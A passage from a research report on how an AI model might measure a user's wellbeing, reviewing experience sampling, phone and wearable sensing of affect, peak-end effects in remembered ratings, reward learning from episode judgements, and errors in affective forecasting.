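The statistical method leaves some doubt about the first finding. The regression that Taquet and colleagues describe predicts an activity from both the person's earlier mood and the mood reported during the activity. Suppose that sport lifts people's mood but that their earlier mood does not affect whether they play. Two people both report a mood of 70 in the afternoon, and only one of them is playing tennis. Because the game lifted the tennis player's mood, that person probably began the day in a lower mood than the other. A regression that holds afternoon mood fixed will therefore find that a low morning mood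 predicts tennis, even though it did not cause the person to play. If housework lowers mood, a good morning mood will likewise appear to predict housework.

This bias pushes the results in the same direction as the finding, and it could explain a little of the pattern or most of it. It would also appear in the ten random splits of the sample that Taquet and colleagues used as a check. They call for experiments that change people's mood and observe what they do next.

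Low mood during an activity is weak evidence that doing it was a mistake, even if hedonic flexibility turns out to be exaggerated. Housework, commuting and work were all associated with a fall in mood, yet few people would be better off if they never did any of them. An assistant that tried to remove every activity with a low rating would therefore remove useful ones. The benefits of such activities come later and may never show up in a rating that anyone would connect with them.

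Comforting activities have a different problem, because people can give a low rating even when the activity has lifted them from a lower mood, as may be true of the scroller at eleven. If people do turn to pleasant activities when they feel bad and save chores for when they feel good, raw ratings will systematically make comforts look worse than they are and chores look better. To tell whether scrolling helped her, an assistant would ideally have her mood before she picked up the phone and ratings from similar evenings when she did something else.

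### Inferring affect from phones and wearables

Getting ratings before, during and after everything a person does would take an intolerable number of prompts, so researchers have tried to infer affect from data that devices collect anyway. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful tests. In three yearly rounds from 2020 to 2022, students at a Korean university used their own Android phones and wore Fitbits for about four weeks at a time. The 282 students answered 53,139 prompts. The models predicted whether each rating was high or low from the sensor data up to that moment, without the person's earlier ratings as inputs.

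The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high moment above a randomly chosen low one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the best model for each feeling. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person feels.

| Feeling | Same people, later days | New people, same year | Students from another year |
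|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Arousal | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Stress | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Valence comes closest to what is needed to calculate total utility. Given one of the scroller's better moments and one of her worse ones, a model with an AUROC of 0.60 would pick the better one six times out of ten. Anger was easier to predict, with an AUROC of 0.67, but only the 2022 students rated it. The same students' reports of feeling depressed were barely predictable, at 0.55.

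For the first column, Zhang and colleagues counted a rating as high or low relative to each person's own median. This makes the test fair, because a model could gain little from knowing that someone is generally cheerful. But even a perfect score would not yield total utility, because the model learns only whether a moment is better than usual for that person, and someone who is miserable all month also has better-than-usual moments.

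A personal record could reveal more than these figures suggest. The models used summaries of sensor readings, and Zhang and colleagues did not test models that learn from the raw signals or from their sequence. The models also had nothing like the full screen captures described in the previous section. A language model that could read the scroller's message to a friend about her awful day would have much better evidence of how she felt than her step count, at least on days when she wrote such a message.

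*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) also found a signal in a clinical sample. The researchers trained models on 195 people with depression and tested them on another 50. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about affect, motivation, interest and pleasure. But they generally needed at least two hours of sensor data, which is as long as the scroller's whole session. Such a model may detect a bad evening but will have difficulty determining whether her mood fell before or after she picked up the phone.

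### The baseline of a person's average

Beating chance is a low bar, because an assistant that has asked someone about their mood for a week can already guess their average every time. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (2026) criticises two earlier studies for not comparing their models with this guess, and concludes that it is unclear whether the sensors added anything. In one study, predicted and reported hourly moods correlated at about 0.59. In the other, with 220 college students, the best personalised model predicted negative affect with a typical error (root mean square) of 12.82 points on a 100-point scale. If a student's negative affect varies around its average with a standard deviation of 12 points, guessing the average every time gives a lower error of 12.

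*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (2026) found that phone data improved on the person's average only for negative affect, and that the average accounted for a substantial share of the models' performance. This result is discouraging for an assistant because the main reason to want momentary affect is to learn which parts of a person's day feel better than others, and the average can't show that.

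Some studies of scrolling itself report much better results. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites work by Ruensuk and colleagues, who predicted brief emotional states during social-media browsing with high accuracy from a phone's built-in sensors. It also cites Gebhardt and colleagues, who distinguished up to eight emotional states during scrolling and found that behaviour alone was enough to do so. Emotions may well be easier to predict when people are all doing the same thing on the same kind of screen than when students are going about their day. Accuracy can also be inflated if moments from one session appear in both the training and the test data, because a model can then succeed by recognising the session. *Before You Scroll Again* mentions another model that predicted daily stress with 75% accuracy. That would be impressive if half the days were stressful, but if only a quarter were,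 a model could match it by predicting no stress every day.

### Screens, faces and bodies

A screen capture shows what a person was looking at, and software can rate how pleasant the picture is. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026) used a vision model to score each screenshot from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), based partly on its faces, scenes and objects. In a validation study, the model's agreement with human raters was 0.40 for valence and 0.61 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement. The interval for valence was wide, from 0.16 to 0.58.

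Even if the raters had agreed more closely, they were judging the screenshots, not the feelings of the people who saw them. Someone can enjoy a sad film, or feel lonely while looking at pictures of a cheerful party. The daily scores in *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* may be useful for studying what people are exposed to. But an assistant that treated them as a measure of the user's mood would probably infer that comedy clips make her happy, whether or not they do.

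Facial expressions are more direct evidence of feeling. In a colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, an observer in the room estimated each of 53 patients' discomfort every minute. The average of the observer's highest and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings of the procedure. People can evidently see strong pain in others, but most feelings that a phone camera would record at midnight are much milder.

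*Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring people's candid smiles while they use their phones. More intense daily smiling was associated with more physical activity and light exposure, but the coefficients were only 0.043 and 0.038, and the interval for physical activity nearly reached zero. The study found no significant association with phone use. Smiles may help researchers compare large groups, because individual differences average out. They are a less reliable sign of one person's well-being, since people smile out of politeness and can be content without smiling.

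*Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* (Broekharst, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews bodily measures more generally, including heart rate variability, breathing, facial expression and walking speed. These measures place little burden on people and avoid the biases of self-report, but it is hard to convert beats per minute into units of good and bad. Broekharst and colleagues mention standardised scores as one way to put different measures on a common scale. However, a standardised score of zero means average for the group or person, so the problem of finding the neutral point remains.

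### What prompting costs

The alternative is to ask people how they feel, but they often don't answer. Zhang and colleagues sent their students 15 prompts a day in 2020, 12 in 2021 and 10 in 2022. On days with at least one answer, the students answered an average of 6.7, 7.0 and 7.0 prompts. The response rate rose from about 45% to 70%, but the number of answers barely changed, so students may answer about seven prompts a day whether they receive 10 or 15. The rounds also differed in other ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not fully explain the higher rate. These rates overstate how often people respond, because they omit days without any answers and participants whom the researchers excluded for answering too rarely.

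Prompt schedules also leave gaps. The app in the study by Taquet and colleagues sent prompts between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless the user changed the hours. With the default hours, the scroller would never have received a prompt while scrolling.

Researchers mostly avoid fatigue by keeping studies short. Peeters and colleagues found a median length of ten days among 162 experience-sampling studies, and they note that questionnaire length is linked to how often and how carefully people respond. An assistant might collect ratings for years, and a ten-day study gives little evidence about whether people would still answer honestly in the third month.

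Asking people how they feel may also change their answers. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Frequent questions about mood may make people more aware of their feelings and lead them to behave or feel differently. Or the feelings may stay the same while people change how they report them. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (2026) lists some possible causes of such changes in reporting, including a shift in people's internal standards and a lower threshold for reporting something. If the scroller's midnight ratings fell from −1 in January to −2 in March, her evenings might have got worse, or she might have got better at noticing her boredom.

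The evidence on how much this matters is thin and somewhat mixed. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (2024) found that people became clearer about their emotions over the course of a study, whether they received many prompts a day or few. If the prompts were responsible, we would expect more prompts to have a larger effect. Kahneman and colleagues cite three studies in which reporting feelings during an episode had little or no effect on how people later judged it. Those episodes, such as film clips and medical procedures, lasted between a few minutes and about an hour, so the studies cannot rule out a slow change over months.

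*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing* recommends starting with a period of prompts to learn how a particular person's feelings relate to their data, then using the sensors to fill in between a smaller number of prompts. Because the sensors add so little at present, most of the information would still come from the prompts. Some questions do not need many. Suppose the assistant sends the scroller one prompt a night, at a random minute between eleven and one, and she answers half of them. After 30 nights it has 15 ratings. If they average −1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the true average of the evenings she rated is probably between about −1.8 and −0.2. The phone log can supply the other part of the calculation, which is how long she scrolled, to the minute.

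The unanswered prompts are a bigger worry than the small sample. If she ignored the assistant on nights she was enjoying herself, and those nights averaged +1, then the average across all her evenings was zero.

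## Remembered experience: peak-end effects and ratings given afterwards

The next morning, the scroller calls her evening "neither good nor bad", although her ratings between eleven and one averaged −1. Remembered utility like this is much easier to collect than momentary affect, since it takes one question instead of a night of prompts. Whether it can replace the prompts depends on how people combine a long series of feelings into a single judgment.

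When people judge a past episode, they often break a rule that Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) describe as temporal monotonicity: adding moments of misery to an episode should make it worse overall, and adding moments of pleasure should make it better. They say the rule has the force of a logical principle, and people's judgements would obey it if they were sums of the feelings in the episode.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

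An early sign of peak-end effects came from judgements about someone else's discomfort. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a study in which participants saw strings of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes by someone going through something unpleasant, such as loud drilling. Participants judged 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. A simple combination of the worst and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgements, and the length of the episode added only 3%.

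Psychologists call the extra influence of an experience's most intense and last moments on later ratings the "peak-end effect". They call the weak influence of its length "duration neglect". Fredrickson and Kahneman found both when people rated their feelings about short films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film came in two versions, one three times as long as the other, and length had no separate effect on the overall ratings.

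Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether the same pattern could lead people to choose more pain. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in water for 90 seconds, the first 60 at the same temperature and the last 30 while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt but hurt less. The order of the trials varied between students. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, although the short one involved less pain overall.

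The students had also turned a dial throughout both trials to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and it fell by about 2.7 points over the last 30 seconds of the long trial. If the reading at 60 seconds was the worst moment, the average of peak and end is 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The rule also fits the exceptions, since 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

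On average, the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer. They still said that it had caused less discomfort overall, which cannot be right, because it included the whole short trial plus further discomfort. One student muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people neglect duration because they don't consider it when they judge, even when they remember it correctly.

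The study was small. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, which on its own could easily be chance. The two experiments together give 46 of 69, or two-thirds, which is much less likely to be chance. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the students did not choose the long trial because they valued the improvement for its own sake. They report that no student mentioned this as an advantage, and say that after 60 seconds nobody would turn down a dry towel to keep a hand in slowly warming water. They are probably right about the towel, but they did not test this by offering one.

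In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in medicine. Patients having a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted how patients judged the procedure, both immediately afterwards and a month later, while its length had no significant effect. But the researchers did not assign patients to gentle or painful endings, so those with gentle endings may have differed in other ways.

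Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, removed that doubt with a randomised trial of 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor ended the procedure by leaving the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes, which is uncomfortable but not very painful. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in this group and 2.5 in the other. Afterwards, this group rated total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10 and the other at 4.9.

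So a milder ending does improve the memory. The trial is weaker evidence that patients prefer more pain, because the longer procedure lasted only about a minute longer on average, and pain earlier in the procedure happened to be slightly lower in that group. Average pain and duration were uncorrelated across patients, so multiplying the two averages gives a fair estimate of total pain, about 97 for the longer procedure and 99 for the standard one.

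Remembered discomfort in the trial correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain in the last three minutes (0.33), so the correlations do not single out the peak and the end either. The correlation with duration was only 0.10, which fits the theory's prediction that patients neglect duration. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether a doctor ought to prolong pain for the sake of a better memory, a question that comes up later in this report for assistants.

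### Two evenings compared

Suppose someone rates how she feels from 0 (neutral) to 10 every half-hour on two evenings. On evening A she has a long dinner with an old friend, and every rating is 7. On evening B she goes to a club and mostly waits around, but her favourite band plays for half an hour and she ends the night dancing.

| | Half-hourly ratings | Sum | Mean | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
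| Evening A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | 7 | 7 |
| Evening B | 4, 4, 4, 9, 4, 8 | 33 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| First half of A | 7, 7, 7 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| A with a quiet half-hour added | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 47 | 6.7 | 6 |

A is better by 9 points if she wants the most total pleasure, but if she judges them afterwards only by their peak and end, B is better by 1.5 points and she will tell the assistant to book the club again.

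Halving the length of dinner A shows duration neglect. The sum falls from 42 to 21, which makes the dinner worse than the club, but the average of peak and end stays at 7 even though the dinner is an hour and a half shorter. (With a neutral point of 5 instead of 0, the short dinner would still have the higher sum, 6 to 3.) The last row violates temporal monotonicity, because adding a pleasant walk home, rated 5, raises the sum but lowers the remembered score from 7 to 6.

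The mean also stays at 7 when A is halved. A person who neglects duration may therefore be averaging her whole evening rather than only its peak and end, and results from the 2003 trial suggest that many people do something similar. To distinguish the two kinds of averaging, researchers need episodes like B, in which the peak and the end are far from the average. Such episodes are easy to invent but may be rare in ordinary life.

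### How strong the effect is in daily life

Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 effect sizes in a meta-analysis published in 2022. According to Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, the meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end measures and later evaluations, and almost no effect of duration. That correlation is large by the standards of psychology. But the average over the whole experience predicted evaluations about equally well, and an experience with a high average usually also has a good best moment and a good ending. We would therefore expect a high correlation with the peak and end even if people simply averaged.

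Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, separated the effect of average happiness from peak and end effects in 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, participants rated how happy they felt from 1 to 6 several times a day, giving 131,575 ratings. They then answered one or two questions about their happiness as a whole. The study predicted those answers from each person's average, highest and last ratings together. In the table, a weight of 0.52 means that someone whose average rating was one standard deviation higher, with the same highest and last ratings, gave an answer 0.52 standard deviations higher.

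| Question asked afterwards | Average | Best moment | Last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| What was your average response to "I feel happy"? | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average was the strongest predictor every time. For the general question, adding the best and last moments raised the share of variation explained from 45.7% to 48.1%, a real but modest increase. When participants had to estimate their own average response, neither the best nor the last moment had a detectable effect.

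These weights are too small to reverse the ranking of the two evenings. If the peak and the end split a weight of w equally and the mean gets the rest, A scores 7 whatever w is and B scores 5.5 + 3w, so B ranks higher only if w is more than one half. When the weights for the general question are converted back into rating points, the best and last moments together have roughly a third of the total, so a person who remembered her evenings this way would still put the dinner first.

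Participants' best ratings averaged 5.5 on a six-point scale, so their best moments hardly differed, and the study may understate how much such moments matter. Scharbert and colleagues found larger effects when they replaced the best moment with the best day or week. A person's best week had a weight of 0.21 even when the question asked for an average. But a week is a quarter of the whole period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the average, and the researchers warn that the larger weights may be partly a statistical artefact. They also compared people with one another, whereas an assistant has to compare one person's evenings, and that person could use the average to describe her month but a single highlight to describe her Friday.

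Negative feelings followed a different pattern. Peaks mattered more than ends for anxiety, and ends did not matter for stress. People also remembered more anxiety than they had reported at the time. The standardised gap was 1.20 when they were asked about the past four weeks and 0.67 when they were asked for their average response. An assistant asking how anxious its user has been should prefer the second wording but still expect the answer to be too high.

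Other everyday studies that Li and colleagues review also favour averaging. In three national samples that used the day reconstruction method, the average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted how they rated the day, and people largely ignored how the day had ended. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such ratings, but people rated both the episodes and the day from memory, so the same recollections may have shaped both ratings. For holidays of 2 to 16 days, the average over 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people remembered being. For meals, researchers found clear duration neglect but very little effect of peaks or endings.

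Li and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule performs better relative to the averaging rule when an episode is intense and divides clearly into parts. A colonoscopy fits that description much better than an ordinary day does. The delay before people are asked for a rating also matters. In one study, the influence of peaks and ends faded somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, as people began to rely more on general knowledge ("holidays are fun") than on particular moments.

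These effects can be detected only with ratings made at the time. Li and colleagues surveyed 324 hospital outpatients, nearly all within minutes of a consultation, about its main part, its high points and its ending. The three scores correlated with trust in the doctor at 0.84, 0.83 and 0.86. These correlations are too close to show which part of the visit mattered most, and patients who liked the doctor probably rated everything highly.

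### Running impressions and recalled moments

Psychologists have two main explanations for how people judge a past experience. When asked, people may recall a few moments and judge from those, which would favour vivid and recent ones. Or they may keep a running impression during the experience and report it at the end.

Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, tested whether people judge an experience from the moments they recall, using numbers because their values are known. Participants saw seven two-digit numbers in a row, each an amount in a made-up currency. They then recalled as many as they could in 15 seconds and bid for another draw from the sequence, in an auction that rewarded honest bids. If people judge from recalled moments, their bids should follow the average of the numbers they recalled. Overall, the bids followed the average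 of all seven numbers more closely, including those the participants could not recall.

However, the recalled numbers predicted participants' bids better when participants recalled the numbers before bidding. An assistant could produce the same shift by accident. If it asks the clubgoer to describe her evening before rating it, she will probably describe the band, and her rating may depend more on the band than if she had rated the evening first.

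In two further experiments, reported in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) found that most people relied at least partly on a running evaluation, and few on recall alone. Keeping a running evaluation reduced recall. In the first experiment, people who knew that they might have to bid recalled 50% of the numbers, compared with 61% for people who only had to recall them. The running evaluation did not make bids more accurate than bids based on well-remembered numbers would have been.

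Feelings differ from numbers, and few people go to a club expecting to put a price on the evening afterwards. Still, if people do form running impressions of their evenings, that would help explain why their later ratings follow the average so closely. A person's rating could then also contain information about moments she can no longer recall, so an assistant should not discard it just because she cannot explain it.

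### What people want to repeat

Remembered utility can be a poor measure of how an episode felt and still be the best predictor of what a person will do next. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) followed 41 students through their holidays. The students first predicted how they would feel, then answered seven prompts a day on a handheld computer during the trip, and rated it from memory a few days afterwards and again after four weeks. About a week after the last rating, they said on a seven-point scale whether they would take the same trip again.

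All three kinds of rating were related to this wish, but when Wirtz and colleagues analysed them together, only remembered experience predicted it directly. How students had felt during the trip predicted it indirectly, through what they remembered. The students also remembered both more positive and more negative feeling than they had reported at the time. The researchers suspect that people overlook the many neutral moments when they look back.

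Forty-one people are too few to rule out a direct effect of momentary feelings, especially since those feelings were closely related to the memories. The memory rating and the wish to go again were also both summary judgements, made only about a week apart, and this alone would make them correlate. Wirtz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured this wish and not an actual choice.

The colonoscopy trial helps with this last problem because the researchers used billing records to check who came back over a median of 5.3 years. Remembered discomfort significantly predicted whether patients returned, but pain reported during the procedure did not. Among patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Many other things affect whether someone has a second colonoscopy, including what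 the first one found. Still, returning is a real decision about something unpleasant, and the result is consistent with the finding about the students' wishes.

Improving the ending had a less certain effect on whether patients returned. Those with the milder ending returned slightly more often (53% against 48%), but the difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings. A half-point change in how patients rated the experience afterwards may be too small to change their behaviour much.

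These studies show a problem with checking an assistant's model of a person against what she does next. Remembered ratings will tend to predict her choices better than momentary ones. If the clubgoer remembers the club as the better night, she will go back, and the assistant will count this as confirmation of its model. Her return is evidence of what she is likely to choose, but it does not show that she enjoyed the club more while she was there.

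### What a model learns from ratings given afterwards

Many preference-inference systems learn from a judgment of a whole episode and have to work out how much each part contributed to it. In Bewley and Lecue's *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2022), for example, people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour and say which is better, and the system estimates a score for each clip. It assumes that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each time step, so it divides the score equally among the steps. It then averages the shares for each kind of situation.

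Suppose an assistant applied this method to the two evenings, using the scores of someone who remembers only peak and end. Each half-hour of dinner would receive 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17. Each half-hour at the club would receive 8.5 ÷ 6, or about 1.42, including the four she spent waiting. The assistant would conclude that she likes waiting in a club more than talking to her friend, although at the time she rated the waiting 4 and the conversation 7.

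More evenings would help if they included some when she waited and the band never appeared, because her low ratings of those nights would reduce the estimated value of waiting. But some dull activities, such as queueing for a concert, nearly always come before exciting ones, so no number of ordinary evenings would show how much each contributed to the ratings. Bewley and Lecue acknowledge in an appendix that the peak-end rule would break their assumption. They suggest that showing clips in a loop may partly help, presumably because a looping clip has no obvious last moment, but this can't be done with an evening someone has lived through.

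*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes a more flexible learner for cases in which a rating depends on hidden information that builds up over an episode. One of its examples is a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings, which reflect an unknown mix of biases such as the peak-end rule. If a customer's rating followed only the peak-end rule, the hidden information could be just the best moment so far. The same mathematics covers people whose enjoyment actually depends on what came before. A model could therefore predict the ratings very well without showing whether the planner should aim for higher ratings or first correct them for bias.

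People can have good reasons to care about how an experience ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that people's preferences between short segments of behaviour depended on where each segment started and finished, even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward. A segment that finishes in a good position has better prospects, even if nothing good has happened yet. If the clubgoer spent her last half-hour making up with her sister, the ending should count for more than thirty minutes of pleasure. An assistant that treated every effect of endings as a memory error would ignore these reasons.

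Researchers have also used the peak-end rule to interpret interruptions. When a person stops a robot and corrects it, they give evidence about the moments just before. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) considers two assumptions about those moments. Either the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, or its value reached a peak and then dropped. The peak-end rule inspired the second assumption, which may well be sensible for robots. But the link is loose, because the rule describes how people judge an episode afterwards and implies nothing about whether its value rises before it falls.

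### Correcting ratings with a record

A personal record can supply some of what memory leaves out. It shows how long each part of the evening lasted, which is exactly the information that the students in the cold-water study had and did not use. If the assistant also has ratings from some evenings as they happened, it can estimate how a particular person forms her verdicts:

remembered rating = a + b × mean + c × peak + d × end

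Once an assistant knows how much the peak and end of an experience affect the rating a person gives afterwards, it can give less credit to a good ending. It can also ignore those weights and add up the ratings the person gave during the experience to get total utility.

Few people will answer enough prompts for this. If the assistant sends one prompt at a random time each evening, it has a one-in-six chance of catching the half-hour when the band played. Over many evenings, these ratings are enough to estimate her average mood, but the highest of a few scattered ratings will usually be lower than her true peak, so the assistant will have trouble estimating c.

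Peaks and endings are also harder to find in continuous daily life than in a laboratory. *PREFAB* (2026), which studies how people label their own emotions, notes that peaks and endings are difficult to define when an episode consists of several overlapping events. The scroller's session might end with the last video, when she puts down the phone, or when she falls asleep. The peak is unclear too if her evening included one very good clip and one upsetting message. Scharbert and colleagues tried defining the peak as the highest rating and as the most extreme rating in either direction. The highest rating usually predicted better, but they were studying happiness.

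Her answer of "neither good nor bad" has several possible explanations. If one funny clip lifted her to +1 and she put the phone down at −1, the average of peak and end is zero. She may have been in a better mood at breakfast, or she may not have wanted to discuss it. With one prompt a night, the assistant cannot tell which explanation is right.

Asking better questions would burden her less than sending more prompts. Instead of asking how the evening went, the assistant could ask what her mood was on average between eleven and one, which is close to the wording that removed the effect of single moments in the study by Scharbert and colleagues. It could also divide the evening into episodes, as the day reconstruction method does, ask her to rate each one, and take the durations from the phone log. For evening B, she would rate four episodes: the first wait, the band, the second wait and the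 dancing. The ratings would still come from memory, but a single highlight could not determine the rating of the whole night.

The assistant could then show her the result, such as that the waiting took up two of the three hours, which might or might not change her mind. Wirtz and colleagues mention a later report by Kahneman that people in the cold-water experiment still preferred the trial they remembered as less painful, even after researchers had explained the difference to them. If she looks at the figures and still prefers the club, the assistant has learned something it could not have learned from either set of ratings, though it may still not know whether she considered the figures and rejected them or ignored them.

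### Peak bias in learning systems

Even with perfect momentary ratings, an assistant needs a learner that adds them up correctly. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) found in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* that a small neural network can fail to do this. They gave it two paths of ten steps each. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the others. Rewards count for 5% less with each step of delay, so the steady path is worth about 16.05 and the peak path about 12.81.

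The network had to learn these values from experience. It used eligibility traces, which pass some of the credit for a reward back to earlier steps. A setting called λ controls how far back the credit goes, from 0 (one step) to 1 (the whole path). When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5, the network assigned a higher value to the peak path than to the steady one. Veselý and colleagues explain that a large reward produces a large error, which causes a large change in weights that both paths share. The bias disappeared when they used RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large changes.

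They suggest that human peak-end effects may have a similar origin, but one network with 16 hidden units and two artificial paths is weak evidence for that. The training formula they give also allows a simpler explanation. It multiplies the error at each step by another factor of λ, so with λ at 0.3, the error at the tenth step has about 0.00002 times the weight of the error at the first. The network may therefore have learned very little about the later steps, where the steady path earns most of its reward. In that case, the problem would be neglect of late rewards more than attraction to a peak, and neglecting late rewards is nearly the opposite of the human preference for good endings.

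Developers usually train large models with adaptive methods related to RMSprop, so this bias may be uncommon. It is also easy to test for. Before trusting an assistant's learned values, its developers could train it on made-up evenings like A and B, with every half-hourly rating included, and check that it ranks the dinner first.

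## Expected experience: errors in predicting one's own feelings

The scroller never told the assistant how she expected her evenings to feel, so it has no direct evidence of her predicted utility. But her wish to scroll less probably depends on a prediction that her evenings would be better without the videos. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. According to *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review for the Happier Lives Institute, people are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long.

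### Four common errors

The best-known error is impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. Coleman describes a study in which kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale within a year, but later rated the improvement at 15 points. Even a large overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision, and these patients were still right to want the transplant.

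One cause is focalism, which means thinking about the event and forgetting what else will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win but leave out their work deadlines and the car that needs fixing. In a 1998 study by Schkade and Kahneman, which Coleman summarises, people in California and the American Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, at roughly 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet people in both regions expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians did like their weather more, but it made little difference to how they rated their lives.

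Wilson and Gilbert report that people make less extreme forecasts of their feelings when they first think carefully about what else will demand their attention. An assistant with access to someone's calendar could help by pointing out, for example, that the Monday after a match includes a dentist's appointment and two meetings.

Immune neglect means overlooking one's own ability to cope. Riis and colleagues compared dialysis patients with healthy people on a mood scale from −2 to +2. The patients averaged 0.7 and the healthy people 0.8. But the healthy people thought their mood would be −0.4 on dialysis, and the patients thought theirs would be 1.2 if healthy. Focalism could also explain this result, because someone who imagines being on dialysis probably thinks about the machine and not about lunch with friends. The study therefore gives a better idea of how large the error is than of what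 causes it.

Projection bias is the assumption that present tastes will last. A simple economic model treats the prediction as a weighted mix of two utilities:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, future state) + α × u(c, present state)

Here u(c, state) is how much a person enjoys something, c, in a given state, such as hungry or full. When α is 0, her prediction is correct, and when α is 1, she assumes her tastes will not change.

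Suppose someone would rate a lasagne 8 out of 10 when hungry and 2 when full. She is hungry while ordering groceries for an evening when she will already have eaten. If α, the weight her forecast gives to her current state, is 0.5, she predicts 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 and orders a lasagne she will hardly want. If she had ordered after lunch, when full, she would have predicted 2. An assistant with both forecasts could calculate α by dividing the difference between them (3) by the difference in her actual enjoyment (6), but it would need her ratings from both hungry and full evenings.

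The scroller's resolution may have the same weakness. If she makes it in the morning, when she is rested, she may underestimate how much she will want the videos at eleven at night.

### How much of the impact bias comes from the question

Most studies of impact bias follow the same procedure. Before an election, for example, researchers tell people to imagine that their candidate has won and ask how happy they will feel in general. After the election, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the result. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that people misunderstand the first question. Because they have just imagined the victory, they predict how they will feel about it, and researchers then compare this prediction with their overall mood.

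Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 394 students before and after Barack Obama beat John McCain in 2008. Obama supporters gave almost the same average forecast whether asked about their happiness in general (7.43 out of 9) or about his victory (7.50). Afterwards, students asked about their general happiness felt less strongly than they had predicted. Among those asked about the result, McCain supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted and Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. Forecasts and feelings correlated at 0.89 for the question about the result and 0.30 for the general question. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because it pools both sides, and anyone could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory.

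A second experiment concerned exam grades, and most of the students did worse than they had expected. With the usual wording, these students had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 after a disappointing grade, but they later reported 6.36. Another group first predicted how happy they would be with the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. They predicted an average general happiness of 5.40 and later reported 6.03, a gap only a third as large. Their predictions of happiness with the grade itself were nearly correct (4.34 predicted, 4.04 reported).

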